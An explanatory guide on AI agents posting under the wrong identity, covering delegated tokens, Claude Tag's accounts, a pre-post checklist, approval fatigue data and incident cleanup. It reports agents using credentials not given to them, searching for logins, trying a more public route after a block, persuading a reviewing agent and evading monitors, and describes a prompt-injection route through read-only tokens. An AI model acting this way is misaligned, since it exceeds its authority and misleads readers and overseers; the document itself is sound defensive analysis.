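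Ruth's token can also carry a field called "may_act", which identifies who may act for her. The login provider could use it to refuse Tom's agent if that agent presented her token. The provider should also make the requesting program prove its identity. Otherwise, as Jones and colleagues warn, anyone holding a stolen token can exchange it for others.

Having two names in a token doesn't stop another agent from using it. The new token is often still a bearer token, so if triage-agent left it in a settings file, Tom's agent could use it until 14:15. The action would then be logged under Ruth and triage-agent, though neither was involved. The short expiry helps, since with the same expiry, the token Ruth left on the shared machine in March would have been useless by June. Tying the token to a secret key that the agent must use with each request gives stronger protection. *OAuth Actor Profile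 for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to do this for delegated tokens.

The standard doesn't cover what readers see, either. The bug tracker could put "Ruth", "triage-agent" or "triage-agent for Ruth" above the comment, and only the last gives readers the same information as the log. GitHub comes fairly close to this by putting an app's badge over the user's picture.

### When one agent hands work to another

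Suppose triage-agent asks a second agent, log-reader, to look through earlier bug reports for the same fault. This agent has no reason to post anything, so it should get a narrower and shorter-lived token:

| Who holds the token | Whom it acts for | Scope | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Herself | bugs:read comment:write bugs:close | 8 hours |
| triage-agent | Ruth | bugs:read comment:write | 10 minutes |
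| log-reader | Ruth, at triage-agent's request | bugs:read | 2 minutes |

In the last token, the actor field contains another actor field:

```json
"act": {
  "sub": "log-reader@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "triage-agent@example.com" }
}
```

The outermost name is the agent now acting, and the inner one is the agent that acted before it. The standard requires the bug tracker to ignore earlier agents when it checks permissions, so log-reader can't post a comment just because triage-agent could.

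The standard recommends limited scopes and lifetimes but leaves the decision to the login provider, which could give log-reader all the access Ruth has. South describes an alternative, used in token formats called Macaroons and Biscuits, in which an agent can add restrictions to its own token and pass it to a second agent without contacting the login provider. The second agent can't remove those restrictions. This is faster, but it makes the token harder to cancel, because the provider may not know that the copy exists.

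Cancelling an agent's access is awkward even with token exchange. The exchange doesn't itself link the new token to the old ones, so if Ruth withdraws triage-agent's access, log-reader's token may keep working until it expires. Companies can build systems that pass the cancellation on, but the standard doesn't require them to. South suggests also limiting how many times an agent can use a token, since an agent can do a lot in two minutes.

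Agents with narrow permissions can together do more than was intended. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may buy one item and asks two other agents to help. Each of them may buy one item, so together they can buy two. Similarly, if Ruth wants one announcement and two agents each have permission to post one, her colleagues may get it twice, perhaps with different times for the server outage. To prevent this, the agents need a shared record in which one of them reserves the announcement before posting.

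An agent that gets no response from the platform after posting creates a similar problem, because it can't tell whether the post went through. Ordinary software can repeat the request with the same identification number, which lets the platform discard the duplicate. An agent may instead reword the message or try a different tool, and then the platform can't easily recognise the second attempt as a duplicate.

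### How Claude Tag does it

Claude Tag, now in public beta, is a version of Claude that employees can call on in Slack by mentioning it in a message. It combines these designs. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* explains that each private channel has its own Claude identity, with its own access and memory, while the public channels in a workspace share one. A company therefore usually has several identities, although Fortune (2026) reported at the launch in June that everyone in a company could use a single one.

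In channels, Claude Tag uses service accounts. Suppose Ruth asks it in the payments channel to comment on a bug report. Her message starts a session in a sandbox, an isolated environment that contains none of the company's stored credentials. When Claude tries to send the comment, the request goes to Agent Proxy, a credential proxy between the sandbox and the outside world, which checks the destination against an administrator's rules. If the rules allow the request, Agent Proxy fetches the right credential from a separate store, attaches it and sends the request on. Requests to GitHub go through a different proxy.

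The model therefore never holds the credential. It can't print the credential in a reply, save it to a file for another agent to find or use it on a different website. According to Anthropic, an administrator can also limit a credential to one site, one part of a site or read-only requests.

That deals with much of the risk from found credentials, but only if someone has put them behind the proxy. If Ruth pastes a token into the Slack thread, the model can read it. The model can also misuse a credential it can't see. If the rules let Claude comment on bug reports, the proxy will attach the credential even to a rude or mistaken comment.

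### Whose name will appear?

In a channel, Claude usually acts through its own accounts. Its messages come from the Claude app, its pull requests from the Claude GitHub App, and its actions in other tools from the service accounts the administrator created. In a one-to-one direct message, Claude works through the user's account and connections, so most of what it does appears under the user's name.

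Pull requests are the exception. Anthropic states that the Claude GitHub App is the author even when the user asked for the pull request in a direct message, where Claude can access only the code the user has connected. An earlier version of the documentation listed the user as the author in that case, so a developer who learned the old rule would now expect the wrong name.

Channels also have an exception for tasks that need something only Ruth's own connections can reach, such as her calendar. Claude can ask to use those connections. It then works with her permissions, and the work is recorded under her name, although Claude posts the result in the thread.

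| Where Ruth asks | What Claude does | Whose name is on it |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | Replies in the thread | Claude |
| Channel | Comments on a bug through the administrator's connection | Claude's service account |
| Channel | Uses a tool through Ruth's own connection | Ruth |
| Direct message | Uses a tool through Ruth's own connection | Ruth |
| Direct message | Opens a pull request | Claude |

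Suppose Ruth has watched Claude comment on the company's bug tracker for weeks, always under its own name. In the same channel, she then asks it to answer a question on a supplier's support site, which it can reach only through her connection. She could easily assume that Claude will post under its own name there too, but if her connection allows posting, the supplier will see an answer from Ruth.

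Claude asks before it uses her connections, in a prompt that only she can see. But she can tick a box to save her choice for future requests in every channel, and then the prompt stops appearing. Claude still announces in the thread that it is going to use her connections and includes a button to stop it, but this helps only if she is looking at Slack at the time.

Ruth can also choose "Allow with review", which lets her review each result before it appears in the channel. Anthropic describes this as a check on what Claude posts in Slack, and describes no similar check on what Claude does in the connected tool. A user might reasonably expect to approve a message on the supplier's site as well, but could be mistaken.

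This arrangement also weakens one of Anthropic's arguments for separate accounts. *Agent identity in Claude Tag* argues that a shared channel can't give people access to anyone's private documents because it involves no personal credentials. That was a good argument until Anthropic let people bring their personal connections into channels. Other members still can't use Ruth's connections, but everyone in the channel can read what Claude posts after using them.

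Finding out who asked an agent for something can take some work. A pull request from a channel links to the Slack thread, so anyone who can open the thread can see the request. For other tools, the log shows the service account. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Tag has no log listing every task with the person who asked for it, so an administrator may have to search the session transcripts, which are available on the Enterprise plan.

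### The price of a separate account

Anthropic gives two reasons for choosing service accounts in channels. Agents increasingly work long after the person who asked has logged off, and several people in a channel may be steering the same task, so no one person's permissions are obviously the right ones. Both reasons are sound, but a service account also gives everyone in the channel the same access through the agent.

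Anthropic openly says that a channel member who can't open a code repository can ask Claude to read it, if the administrator has given the channel that access. By default, anyone in the Slack workspace can use Claude in a channel, even without a Claude account.

Anthropic suggests that administrators can set a channel's access to suit its least-privileged member. It also reports that the teams that benefit most give Claude generous access from the start. Doing both is often hard, because a channel of thirty people usually includes someone who should see very little.

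Using a person's login in a shared channel has the opposite problem. South gives the example of a finance chief whose agent answers questions in a company chat. The agent can see salary data because the finance chief can, so it may reveal salaries to people in the channel who don't have access to them.

Anthropic plans to have Claude act only if both the channel's settings and the requester's own permissions allow it. That would stop an intern from using Claude to read a private repository they can't open themselves. But if the channel's settings allow access to payroll data and the finance chief asks about salaries, the request passes both checks and everyone in the channel sees the salaries. To prevent that, Claude would have to limit its answer to what everyone in the channel is allowed to see. South reports that there is no standard way to do this.

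It is also harder to tell who is behind an agent's account than a person's. Otsuka and colleagues point out that operators can run thousands of copies of the same model with the same settings at once. If "Helper" posts two contradictory comments on a bug report, they may come from two sessions that had no information about each other. The operator can also replace the model overnight and keep the name. Coworkers who have learned to trust Helper's bug reports would then be relying on a different model's record.

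For the same reason, switching off the account can stop more than the operator intends. If Helper makes one bad post for one employee, switching it off also stops its work for the other 399. Anthropic presents it as an advantage that revoking one identity ends Claude's access everywhere that identity was used, and in an emergency it is. Separate identities for each channel or each running copy would let the operator stop less at once, though someone would have to keep track of them all.

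Other people's websites may not let the agent in. South reports that sites are blocking bots more aggressively, and that well-behaved agents working for a user risk being blocked too. This gives people a reason to prefer impersonation. An agent in Ruth's browser looks like Ruth to the site, so a site that bans bots may let it through while blocking an agent that identifies itself.

One proposed answer is Web Bot Auth, in which an agent attaches a cryptographic signature to its web requests. A site can admit agents from companies it trusts and block the others. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its requests, and the internet services company Cloudflare uses a related method to check signed agents. The signature identifies the service that sent the agent but doesn't show what the user asked the agent to do.

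On balance, an agent should have its own account if it works unattended or takes requests from several people, because nobody reads each message before it appears and putting a person's name on the messages would mislead readers. When one person uses an agent to draft messages and reads them before they go out, impersonation is usually fine. Delegation is better than either if the platform supports it and shows both names, but many platforms don't yet.

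### What a valid credential can't show

If the company had used delegation when Tom asked why the test kept failing, his agent would have had a token with Tom as the subject and the agent as the actor. The comment blaming the third team would have appeared under the agent's name, marked as posted on Tom's behalf, and Ruth would not have received the complaint. But Tom had asked only for a diagnosis, and the token would not have stopped the agent from publishing it.

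Zhou and Zhang illustrate this with an email. A user permits an agent to send one approved summary to Alice, and the system records that permission correctly. But the credential it issues only specifies "send mail". The mail service can check the credential correctly and still deliver the summary to Bob, because it never received the limits on the recipient and the text.

They also state the requirement formally. In simplified form, if P is the set of messages the user has approved and C is the set of messages that the credential and the other checks let through, then

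C ⊆ P,

meaning that every message the system lets through must be one the user approved. For Ruth's request, P may contain a single comment. The scope "comment:write" lets through any comment at all on any report she can reach, so C is vastly larger than P.

A system can bring the two closer by putting more detail into the permission. Zhou and Zhang describe a research design, SUDP, that ties the user's approval to an exact description of the operation. A separate program holds the credential and carries out only the operation that matches. For a post, the description could include the account, the channel and the full text. This is much stricter than a proxy that checks only the destination, but the user has to approve each operation.

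*Binding Biometrics with AI Agent Identifiers for Delegation of Authority* (Benjamin, Jain and Nandakumar, 2026) proposes a way to prove that a person was present. The method ties an agent's token to a scan of the user's face, the agent's identity and the task's limits. In tests on a standard set of face images, the best version recognised the right person 96% of the time and never accepted the wrong one.

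That would make it hard for Ruth to deny having authorised the agent, or for someone else to authorise it in her name. But a face scan shows only that she agreed to the limits of the task when it began. If those limits include commenting on bug reports, the unwanted comment counts as authorised too. In this design, the agent works out which permissions the task needs and presents them to her, so she also has to notice if it has asked for too much.

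Even a precise approval can go out of date. Ruth may withdraw it while the agent is working, or the agent may already have posted the message once. Zhou and Zhang conclude that a system must also track what has happened since the approval, which a credential check alone can't show.

### What is in use and what is still a proposal

There is broad agreement that agents should have traceable identities. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI companies, universities and government bodies, worked on a report that followed a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. It lists traceable identity among ten principles for managing agents. Under the principles, each action should be traceable to a particular agent, the person it was working for and the permission it had. The agent's credentials should be limited in scope and time, and it should not be able to pass them on. The principles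 are guidance, not law, and the contributors left some practical matters to each organisation, such as whether an agent's credentials should expire when the session of the person who authorised it ends.

The technical standards are at very different stages:

| Standard or proposal | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange (RFC 8693) | Puts the user and the agent in one token | Published standard, in use |
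| SPIFFE | Gives each running program a short-lived identity | In use |
| Authorisation in the Model Context Protocol | Uses OAuth to control an agent's access to tools | In use |
| Web Bot Auth | Lets websites recognise an agent's requests | Proposal, though some companies already use parts of it |
| OAuth Actor Profile | Sets a common format for describing the agent in a token | Individual draft |
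| AIMS | Combines existing standards into a design for agent identity | Individual draft |
| NIST concept paper | Identifies areas for work on agent identity | Early guidance |

The standards in use cover the simpler parts of the problem. SPIFFE can show a platform which copy of a program is making a request, but it doesn't determine what that copy may do. OAuth works well for a single handover of access from a user to an agent. Otsuka and colleagues found no standard that covers an agent from when it gets an identity to when it loses it, and the gaps were largest where agents pass work from one to the next.

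The two individual drafts are submissions to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. Anyone can submit one, and many never become standards. Companies describe agents in tokens in different ways, and McGuinness's draft addresses this nuisance. The draft distinguishes the registered application, the person who gave permission and the agent now acting, which matters when one application runs many agents. Its first version appeared on April 30, 2026, with an expiry date of November 1. AIMS is more ambitious, but its security sections were still unwritten when Otsuka and colleagues reviewed it in April.

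NIST, the US standards agency, is at an earlier stage. Its cybersecurity centre has published a concept paper with five areas of focus but no instructions for putting them into practice. Its AI centre, CAISI, began a broader initiative on agent standards in February 2026.

In the meantime, companies such as Microsoft and Okta sell their own systems for managing agents' identities. South warns that these systems work poorly together, so an agent that uses services from several companies may need a separate identity for each.

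Ruth's employer doesn't have to wait for the drafts. If its login provider supports token exchange, the employer can issue short-lived tokens that identify both Ruth and the agent, and record both names in the systems it runs. It has much less control over Slack, GitHub or a supplier's support site, where the platform decides which name readers see.

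## When should an agent stop and ask before it posts?

An agent should stop and ask if it is about to use an account or credential that nobody gave it for the task, or if nobody entitled to approve the message has approved it. It doesn't have to ask before every post. Someone with that authority can approve a daily test report once and let it run for a year, but they can't sensibly approve in advance everything the agent might tell a supplier.

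### A check to run before each post

An agent can run this check itself, but it is better to have the software that sends its messages do it:

1. Find out which account will appear on the post. Slack and GitHub can both report which account a token belongs to, so the software should ask them, using the same token it is about to post with. If it is the wrong account, stop.
2. Find out who supplied the credential and for what purpose. If the agent came across it in a file, or somebody supplied it for a different job, stop and ask for the right one.
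3. Work out who will see the message, including anyone who will get a copy by email.
4. Work out whether anyone could withdraw it. Ruth can delete a Slack message, but she can't recall an email or undo what a reader has already done.
5. Look for an approval from someone entitled to give it, and make sure it covers this account, these readers and this text. If there isn't one, save the message as a draft and ask.

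Steps 3 and 4 determine how specific the approval in step 5 must be. A standing approval is enough for a routine message that ten teammates will see and Ruth can delete. If a message is going to strangers and nobody can take it back, a person should read the final text.

Software can look up the answers to step 1 and most of step 3. Steps 2 and 5 are harder because they require records of what each credential is for and what people have approved, which many organisations don't keep. Without these records, the model has to judge for itself, and Claude Opus 4.6 used a GitHub token that it had identified as someone else's.

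### Three posts

Here is the check applied to three invented cases. In the first, an agent posts a list of failed tests to the payments channel every morning. In the second, an agent working on Ruth's code finds a fault in a supplier's software and plans to report it in the supplier's public GitHub repository. In the third, an agent finds at 2 a.m. that anyone on the internet can open a folder of customers' invoices.

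| | Status update | Bug report to a supplier | Security warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which account will appear? | The agent's own | ruth-home, Ruth's personal account | The agent's own |
| Who supplied the credential, and for what? | Ruth's employer, for posting at work | Ruth, for her hobby projects | Ruth's employer, for posting at work |
| Who will see the message? | The payments team | Anyone on the internet | One engineer or the whole company, depending on where it goes |
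| Can anyone withdraw it? | Yes, though some people will have read it | Only partly, since GitHub may already have emailed it to people | Not after someone has acted on it |
| Has anyone approved it? | Yes, as a daily report | No | Only if the employer planned for such warnings |
| What should the agent do? | Post it | Save a draft and ask Ruth | Alert the engineer on call if the employer has approved that, and otherwise message Ruth |

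The approval for the status update covers only a list of tests. The agent needs a new approval before it adds that the third team's careless change broke them. The employer can enforce this by having the software accept only test names and results.

The bug report fails at step 2. Switching to ruth-work would fix that, but Ruth would still need to read the report, partly because its logs might contain server names or customer data. Waiting until morning would do little harm.

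Waiting is much riskier in the third case. The best message is a private one to somebody who can close the folder, since an announcement in a large channel would tell more people where the invoices are. If the employer has approved such alerts, the agent should send one immediately. If not, it can still message Ruth, who gave it the task, but it shouldn't borrow an administrator's token to close the folder itself. If Ruth is asleep, the invoices may stay exposed until morning, so the employer has good reason to approve such alerts in advance.

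Apparent urgency should not be enough for an agent to skip the check, because people can fake an emergency, as a researcher did with the agent Ash.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave. In the 2025 version of its document, the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions when appropriate. The current version, which OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced on October 29, 2026, is organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent.

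Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compares the old and new versions of the spec. Under the new one, a model should check with people when it expects that they might not endorse their own request on reflection, for example by pointing out that a user may regret sending an angry email. But it should not treat its prediction of what the user will decide as "a decision the user has already made". Likewise, an agent that correctly predicts Ruth would approve its bug report should not post it as if she already had.

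A model that lacks access should not get around the restriction through delegation or indirect action. This rules out asking a second agent to publish something the first isn't allowed to. Borrowing a colleague's token to get past a login page seems to break at least the spirit of the same rule.

The new version also tells models to treat the side effects of their actions as real, even if the task looks like a test or a training run, unless someone has explicitly told them otherwise. OpenAI has good reason to want this because its agents sent data from its training and testing systems to real websites.

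One change loosens the rules by moving the principle that a model should control and communicate its side effects from the root level, which users can't override, to the user level, which they can. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports an AI model's assessment that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on judgement than on rules. When Claude meets an obstacle, such as a denied permission, it should be wary of reasoning that would let it finish some version of the task anyway. It may report that it sees no way to do the task as specified, which is much better, according to the constitution, than subverting a safeguard. In long tasks, Claude should look for ways to avoid delays, such as asking a question and working on something else in the meantime. But it should take special care before potentially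 destructive actions, because that is usually when a pause is most worthwhile.

Under these passages, a model without a GitHub login should ask for one. The guidance on posting is less clear. A bug report doesn't destroy anything, so a model could follow the advice on destructive actions and still file one without asking. The constitution's broader guidance, that Claude should stay within what it has been asked and authorised to do, covers this case better.

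Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models don't always behave that way. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Claude Mythos Preview, which came out after Anthropic published its constitution in January 2026, still sometimes searched for credentials it lacked.

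### Limits outside the model

An operator can also tell an agent not to post, but such instructions work only if the model follows them, and system prompts failed to stop Opus 4.6 from improvising. It is safer to make posting impossible without a person's help. There are three common ways to do this:

- With a draft-only tool, the agent can write a message but can't send it.
- An approval gate is a technical stop that holds an action until a person approves it.
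- A read-only token lets the agent read from a platform, which should refuse any attempt to post with it.

Any of these can fail if the agent has another way to post. If nibzard had given Codex a tool for drafting bug reports, Codex could still have filed one through gh, which was logged in. The operator has to remove the other logins too.

Blocking one route can lead an agent to try a more public one. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, points out that agents are designed to look for another path when someone denies them permission. It notes that this is often useful, but can feel like overreach if the person objected to the action, not just the method. In a case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. An automatic check blocked the attempt.

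GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which run agents inside repositories, separate writing a message from publishing it. The agent has read-only permissions by default, and a separate job creates any issue or comment the agent requests. According to GitHub, this limits the damage from a misbehaving agent and lets companies add an approval gate before anything is published. The separate job is also a good place to run the five-step check, because the agent can't skip it there.

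OpenClaw, the open-source agent, has a narrower safeguard for Slack. A user can give it both a bot token and their own user token, which lets it read private channels the bot hasn't joined. The user token is read-only by default to prevent "accidental sends as the user", according to the note on the code change that introduced it, *feat(slack): add userToken for read-only access to DMs and private channels*. OpenClaw therefore reads with the user's token when it can and posts with the bot's. According to its documentation, it posts with the user token only if someone has turned off the read-only setting and no bot token is available.

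This is a sensible default, but an unwanted message would still go out under the bot's name. The setting is also part of OpenClaw, not Slack, so if Ruth's token includes the chat:write scope, an agent that finds the token in a settings file could use it to post as her directly through Slack. She can prevent this by granting only the scopes the note lists for the user token, which are all for reading or searching, so that Slack would refuse the post.

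### Read-only tokens that can open issues

A "read-only" token may still be able to post. In a thread on GitHub's community forum, *Fine-grained PAT with "read-only" Issues permissions can still create issues*, users report that personal access tokens (PATs) with this permission can open issues in public repositories. The person who started the thread did this in a repository belonging to the company Grafana, then deleted the issue. Another user found the same behaviour with the tokens that GitHub issues to apps. When it introduced fine-grained tokens, GitHub (2022) gave the example of a token that can "only read issues and do nothing else".

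The users think GitHub doesn't require the token to have write permission because anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue in most public repositories. That is plausible, but nobody from GitHub confirms it in the thread. The person who started the thread points out that GitHub's documentation lists write permission as a requirement for creating issues.

If an agent can read private code and open public issues, a stranger could hide instructions in something it reads and get it to publish the code. An operator may miss this risk if they think a read-only token makes an agent safe to leave alone. The reports concern repositories that the token's owner had selected or controlled, so they don't show that a read-only token would have let nibzard's agent file its report with Wokwi. An operator should test a token on an unimportant public repository before relying on it.

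GitHub also lets repository owners restrict new issues to collaborators. It later extended permission to open issues to people who help sort them but can't change the code (*Triage role can bypass issue creation restrictions*, 2026). The restriction would keep out most agents that strangers run, but not an agent using a collaborator's login. It would also keep out most bug reports from strangers.

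### Do people read what they approve?

The main objection to approval gates is that people who see too many prompts stop reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%.

Careful reviewers can still have a high approval rate, because most commands are harmless. If one post in 200 is wrong, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.5% of posts. The share of bad commands that people catch is a more useful measure, and Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, it replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected the command. They caught about 17% of such commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

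Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check, so it had a reason to emphasise the weaknesses of human review. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where a mistake couldn't hurt their own projects. People may read more carefully when a message will carry their name. But 13.6% is so low that reviewers could do several times better and still miss half of the dangerous commands.

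Knowing about the risk doesn't seem to make developers much more careful. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers who use coding agents. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The study suggests that the heaviest users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions without close review, so knowing about incidents probably isn't what makes people careless. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review.

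Part of the problem is that approval prompts often show too little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, found that most prompts in real products show only a command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some cases involved both). For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the person approving it can't see what the script does.

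Before it posts, an agent can make clear what the user is approving by showing the account name, the readers and the full text, much as an email program does before someone presses send. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests also showing whether the user can undo the action. Some evidence suggests that people respond more to prompts that contain more substance. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. But some users may reject a plan because they want the work done differently, so these rejections aren't evidence that they would notice a wrong account.

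### Letting software approve the routine posts

The other answer to approval fatigue is to have software decide which actions need a person's approval. Claude Code's auto mode uses a second AI model to check actions that its simpler rules don't already allow. For example, it blocks an agent that starts searching for other credentials after a login fails, or that tries to share a script on a public GitHub page. It also checks whether the destination of a code upload or pull request is public, private or trusted, which is part of step 3. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode goes back to asking the user, or ends the session if there is no user to ask. OpenAI takes a similar approach with dots, its always-on agents. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users can set their own rules, and a separate check runs before a dot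 acts.

In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The testers caught only six of those it allowed, so adding their review would have raised the total to 943.

The automatic check did less well in an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted, missing 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's history. The check is therefore weakest at step 5, the step that matters most for unapproved messages.

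In Irregular's LinkedIn experiment, one agent talked a reviewing agent into approving a password. An agent has less opportunity to persuade Anthropic's checking model, which sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### What a week of checking costs

A calculation with invented figures can help decide which posts a person should read. Suppose a company's agents make 200 posts a week, 20 of which go outside the organisation, and each post has a 0.5% chance of appearing under the wrong account. That is an average of one error a week. An internal error takes ten minutes to sort out, and an external one takes five hours.

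Without any check, the errors cost an average of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 300 = 39 minutes a week. The company could have someone spend a minute reading each post, have them read only the 20 external posts, or use an automatic account check that catches 90% of errors. If the reviewer never misses an error, the results are:

| Check | Review time per week | Errors left per week | Time spent on those errors | Total time |
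|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 minutes | 1 | 39 minutes | 39 minutes |
| Review all 200 posts | 200 minutes | 0 | 0 minutes | 200 minutes |
| Review the 20 external posts | 20 minutes | 0.9 | 9 minutes | 29 minutes |
| Automatic account check | 0 minutes | 0.1 | 3.9 minutes | 3.9 minutes |
| Automatic check and review of external posts | 20 minutes | 0.09 | 0.9 minutes | 20.9 minutes |

Reviewing everything takes far more time than the errors do, even though the catch rate in the table is optimistic. If the reviewer caught only 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, 200 minutes of review a week would prevent about one error every seven weeks. The automatic check takes by far the least time. Even if it wrongly stopped two posts a week, sorting those out would probably take only a few minutes.

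Once the automatic check is in place, reviewing the external posts prevents only one more wrong-account error every 100 weeks. On these figures, preventing that error would justify 20 minutes of review a week only if it took more than 33 hours to sort out. But a reviewer can also catch messages that Ruth didn't approve, that contain a customer's data or that are untrue, which an account check can't detect. Those errors may be more common and more harmful than a wrong name. There are only four external posts per working day, so the reviewer has a good chance of actually reading them.

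## What should be done after a message has gone out under the wrong account?

Suppose Ruth learns about the comment on the bug report at 9:20 on June 10, when the third team writes to ask why she blamed them in front of the whole company. Tom's agent posted the comment at 14:07 the day before, using the token she had left on the shared machine. Deleting the comment, as many people in her position would, could remove the best evidence that she didn't write it. It would also leave her token on the machine, where another agent could find it.

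### The order of the response

It is better to work through six steps, most of which take only a few minutes:

1. Stop the agent. It may still be working, and if it notices that its comment has gone, it may post another.
2. Save the message and the logs, because the later steps will change what the bug tracker shows.
3. Revoke the credential. Stopping Tom's agent doesn't stop other agents that can read the same settings file.
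4. Correct or remove the message, so that no more readers act on it.
5. Tell the account holder and the people who have already read the message. If the correction is up by then, they can go and read it.
6. Look for other posts. This can take days, and the rest shouldn't wait for it.

The order of these steps can change. If Tom notices the comment first, he should phone Ruth immediately, since she may be the only person who can revoke the token. If the message contains a working password, somebody should change the password at once while others save the evidence.

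OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, describes a monitor that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can automatically halt the conversation. The agent keeps working during the review, so its message may already be public by the time the monitor stops it. A flag from this monitor means only that somebody should check what the agent did. It still makes sense to stop the agent first and check afterwards, because an operator can restart a harmless task. Tom should end the run without wiping the machine, since the run log and the settings file are probably on it.

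Looking for other posts under the wrong account takes two searches, one for everything the agent did and one for everything anyone did with the token. The first would find a comment that Tom's agent posted through another login, and the second would find one that a different agent posted with Ruth's token in May.

An automated search can miss things. Anthropic had an AI agent search 141,000 transcripts of its model tests for cases in which a model had attacked outside systems. According to ITPro, the search found three but missed a fourth, which Anthropic discovered in August while assembling transcripts for METR. Ruth's company has far less to check. The bug tracker can probably list everything her account has posted since March, and she can read the list herself.

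### When one step gets in the way of another

Once Ruth deletes the comment, the company may have no complete copy of it. The agent's run log should contain the text it sent, but not the replies or any later edits. A screenshot is quick and records what readers saw, but it may omit the comment's ID and exact time. The security staff need those to match the comment with the run log, so they should also export the bug report with its history.

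Revoking a token can leave a program unable to delete a message. On Slack, a program with a bot token can delete only that bot's own messages, and a program with a user token can delete only what the user could. If the employer revokes the only token for Helper, its shared agent account, no program can delete Helper's messages as Helper, though a workspace administrator usually can. If the message went out under Ruth's own account, she can still log in to Slack and delete it by hand.

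Before revoking the token, staff should work out who will be able to remove the message afterwards. If nobody will, they can issue a new token to a person and then revoke the old one. This takes more work than leaving the old token active until the cleanup is over, but it stops anyone else with a copy from using it. Staff should also record the old token's scopes and when it was last used, because a service may stop listing them once the token is gone.

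Suspending the whole account is usually a mistake. It locks out the account holder and can damage the evidence. When GitHub disabled an account in the Fedora case, the account's comments lost their author's name.

There is also a choice between correcting a message and removing it. For Ruth's comment, a correction is better. The third team has already replied, and if the comment disappears, their reply will answer nothing. She could edit the comment to add a warning at the top, then post a reply:

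> An AI agent posted the comment above from my account without my knowledge. I haven't checked its claims about the other team's change. Tom is looking for the cause and will post it here.

The reply matters because editing a comment often sends no new notification, so someone who read the original by email may never see the edit. Removal is better for text that does harm as long as people can read it, such as a customer's address or an attack on a named person.

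### What each platform can take back

The platforms' own rules leave the sender with very different powers:

| Where the message is | What the sender can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Gmail can hold a message back for up to 30 seconds. Outlook can recall one sent within the same organisation | Any copy that has reached another organisation |
| Slack | Delete or edit it, if the workspace allows this | Notification emails, and the old text if the company has set Slack to keep it |
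| GitHub issue | Edit or close it. Deleting it takes admin permission in the repository | Notification emails and earlier versions of the text |
| Git history | Add a commit that reverses the change, or rewrite the history | Copies of the old commit on other people's computers and in forks |
| npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages | Withdraw a package within 72 hours if no other package there depends on it | Copies that people have downloaded |

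Gmail waits a few seconds before sending a message, and its undo button cancels the message if the user clicks in that time. The button can't retrieve a message that has already gone out, so it is little use when an agent sent the message and the user wasn't watching.

If Ruth's agent files an unwanted report in a supplier's GitHub repository, she can close it and edit the text, but she will normally have to ask the supplier to delete it. There may be exceptions, since a user who opened a test issue at Grafana with a read-only token managed to delete it. Ruth can delete her own comments, but GitHub will show that somebody deleted one. If she edits a comment instead, readers can still open the earlier versions unless somebody removes them.

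Git makes it easy to undo the effect of a change but hard to erase the change itself. Reverting a commit adds a new one and leaves the old one in the history. Projects usually want this because it preserves the record of the mistake. A revert doesn't change software that has already shipped, so the Anaconda team also needed a new release. Rewriting the history removes the commit from the project's own branch, but GitHub warns that it may still be available in copies and forks, in pull requests that mention it, and through its direct address. For a leaked password, GitHub advises revoking it first.

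Package registries are stricter, because other people's software may stop working if a package vanishes. After 72 hours, npm lets an owner withdraw a package only if nothing in the registry depends on it, it had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week, and it has a single owner. The version number can never be reused. The owner can instead mark the release as deprecated, so that people who install it see a warning. If an agent publishes a faulty release from Ruth's account, that warning and a corrected version will probably help users more than trying to withdraw the release.

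### Copies that survive

After a message is deleted, copies most often survive in notification emails. When the agent comments on the bug report, the tracker emails the text to everyone who follows the report, and deleting the comment doesn't remove those emails. The text may also remain in phone previews, in a Slack channel that reposts new bug reports, in search engines and in the memory file of another agent that has read it.

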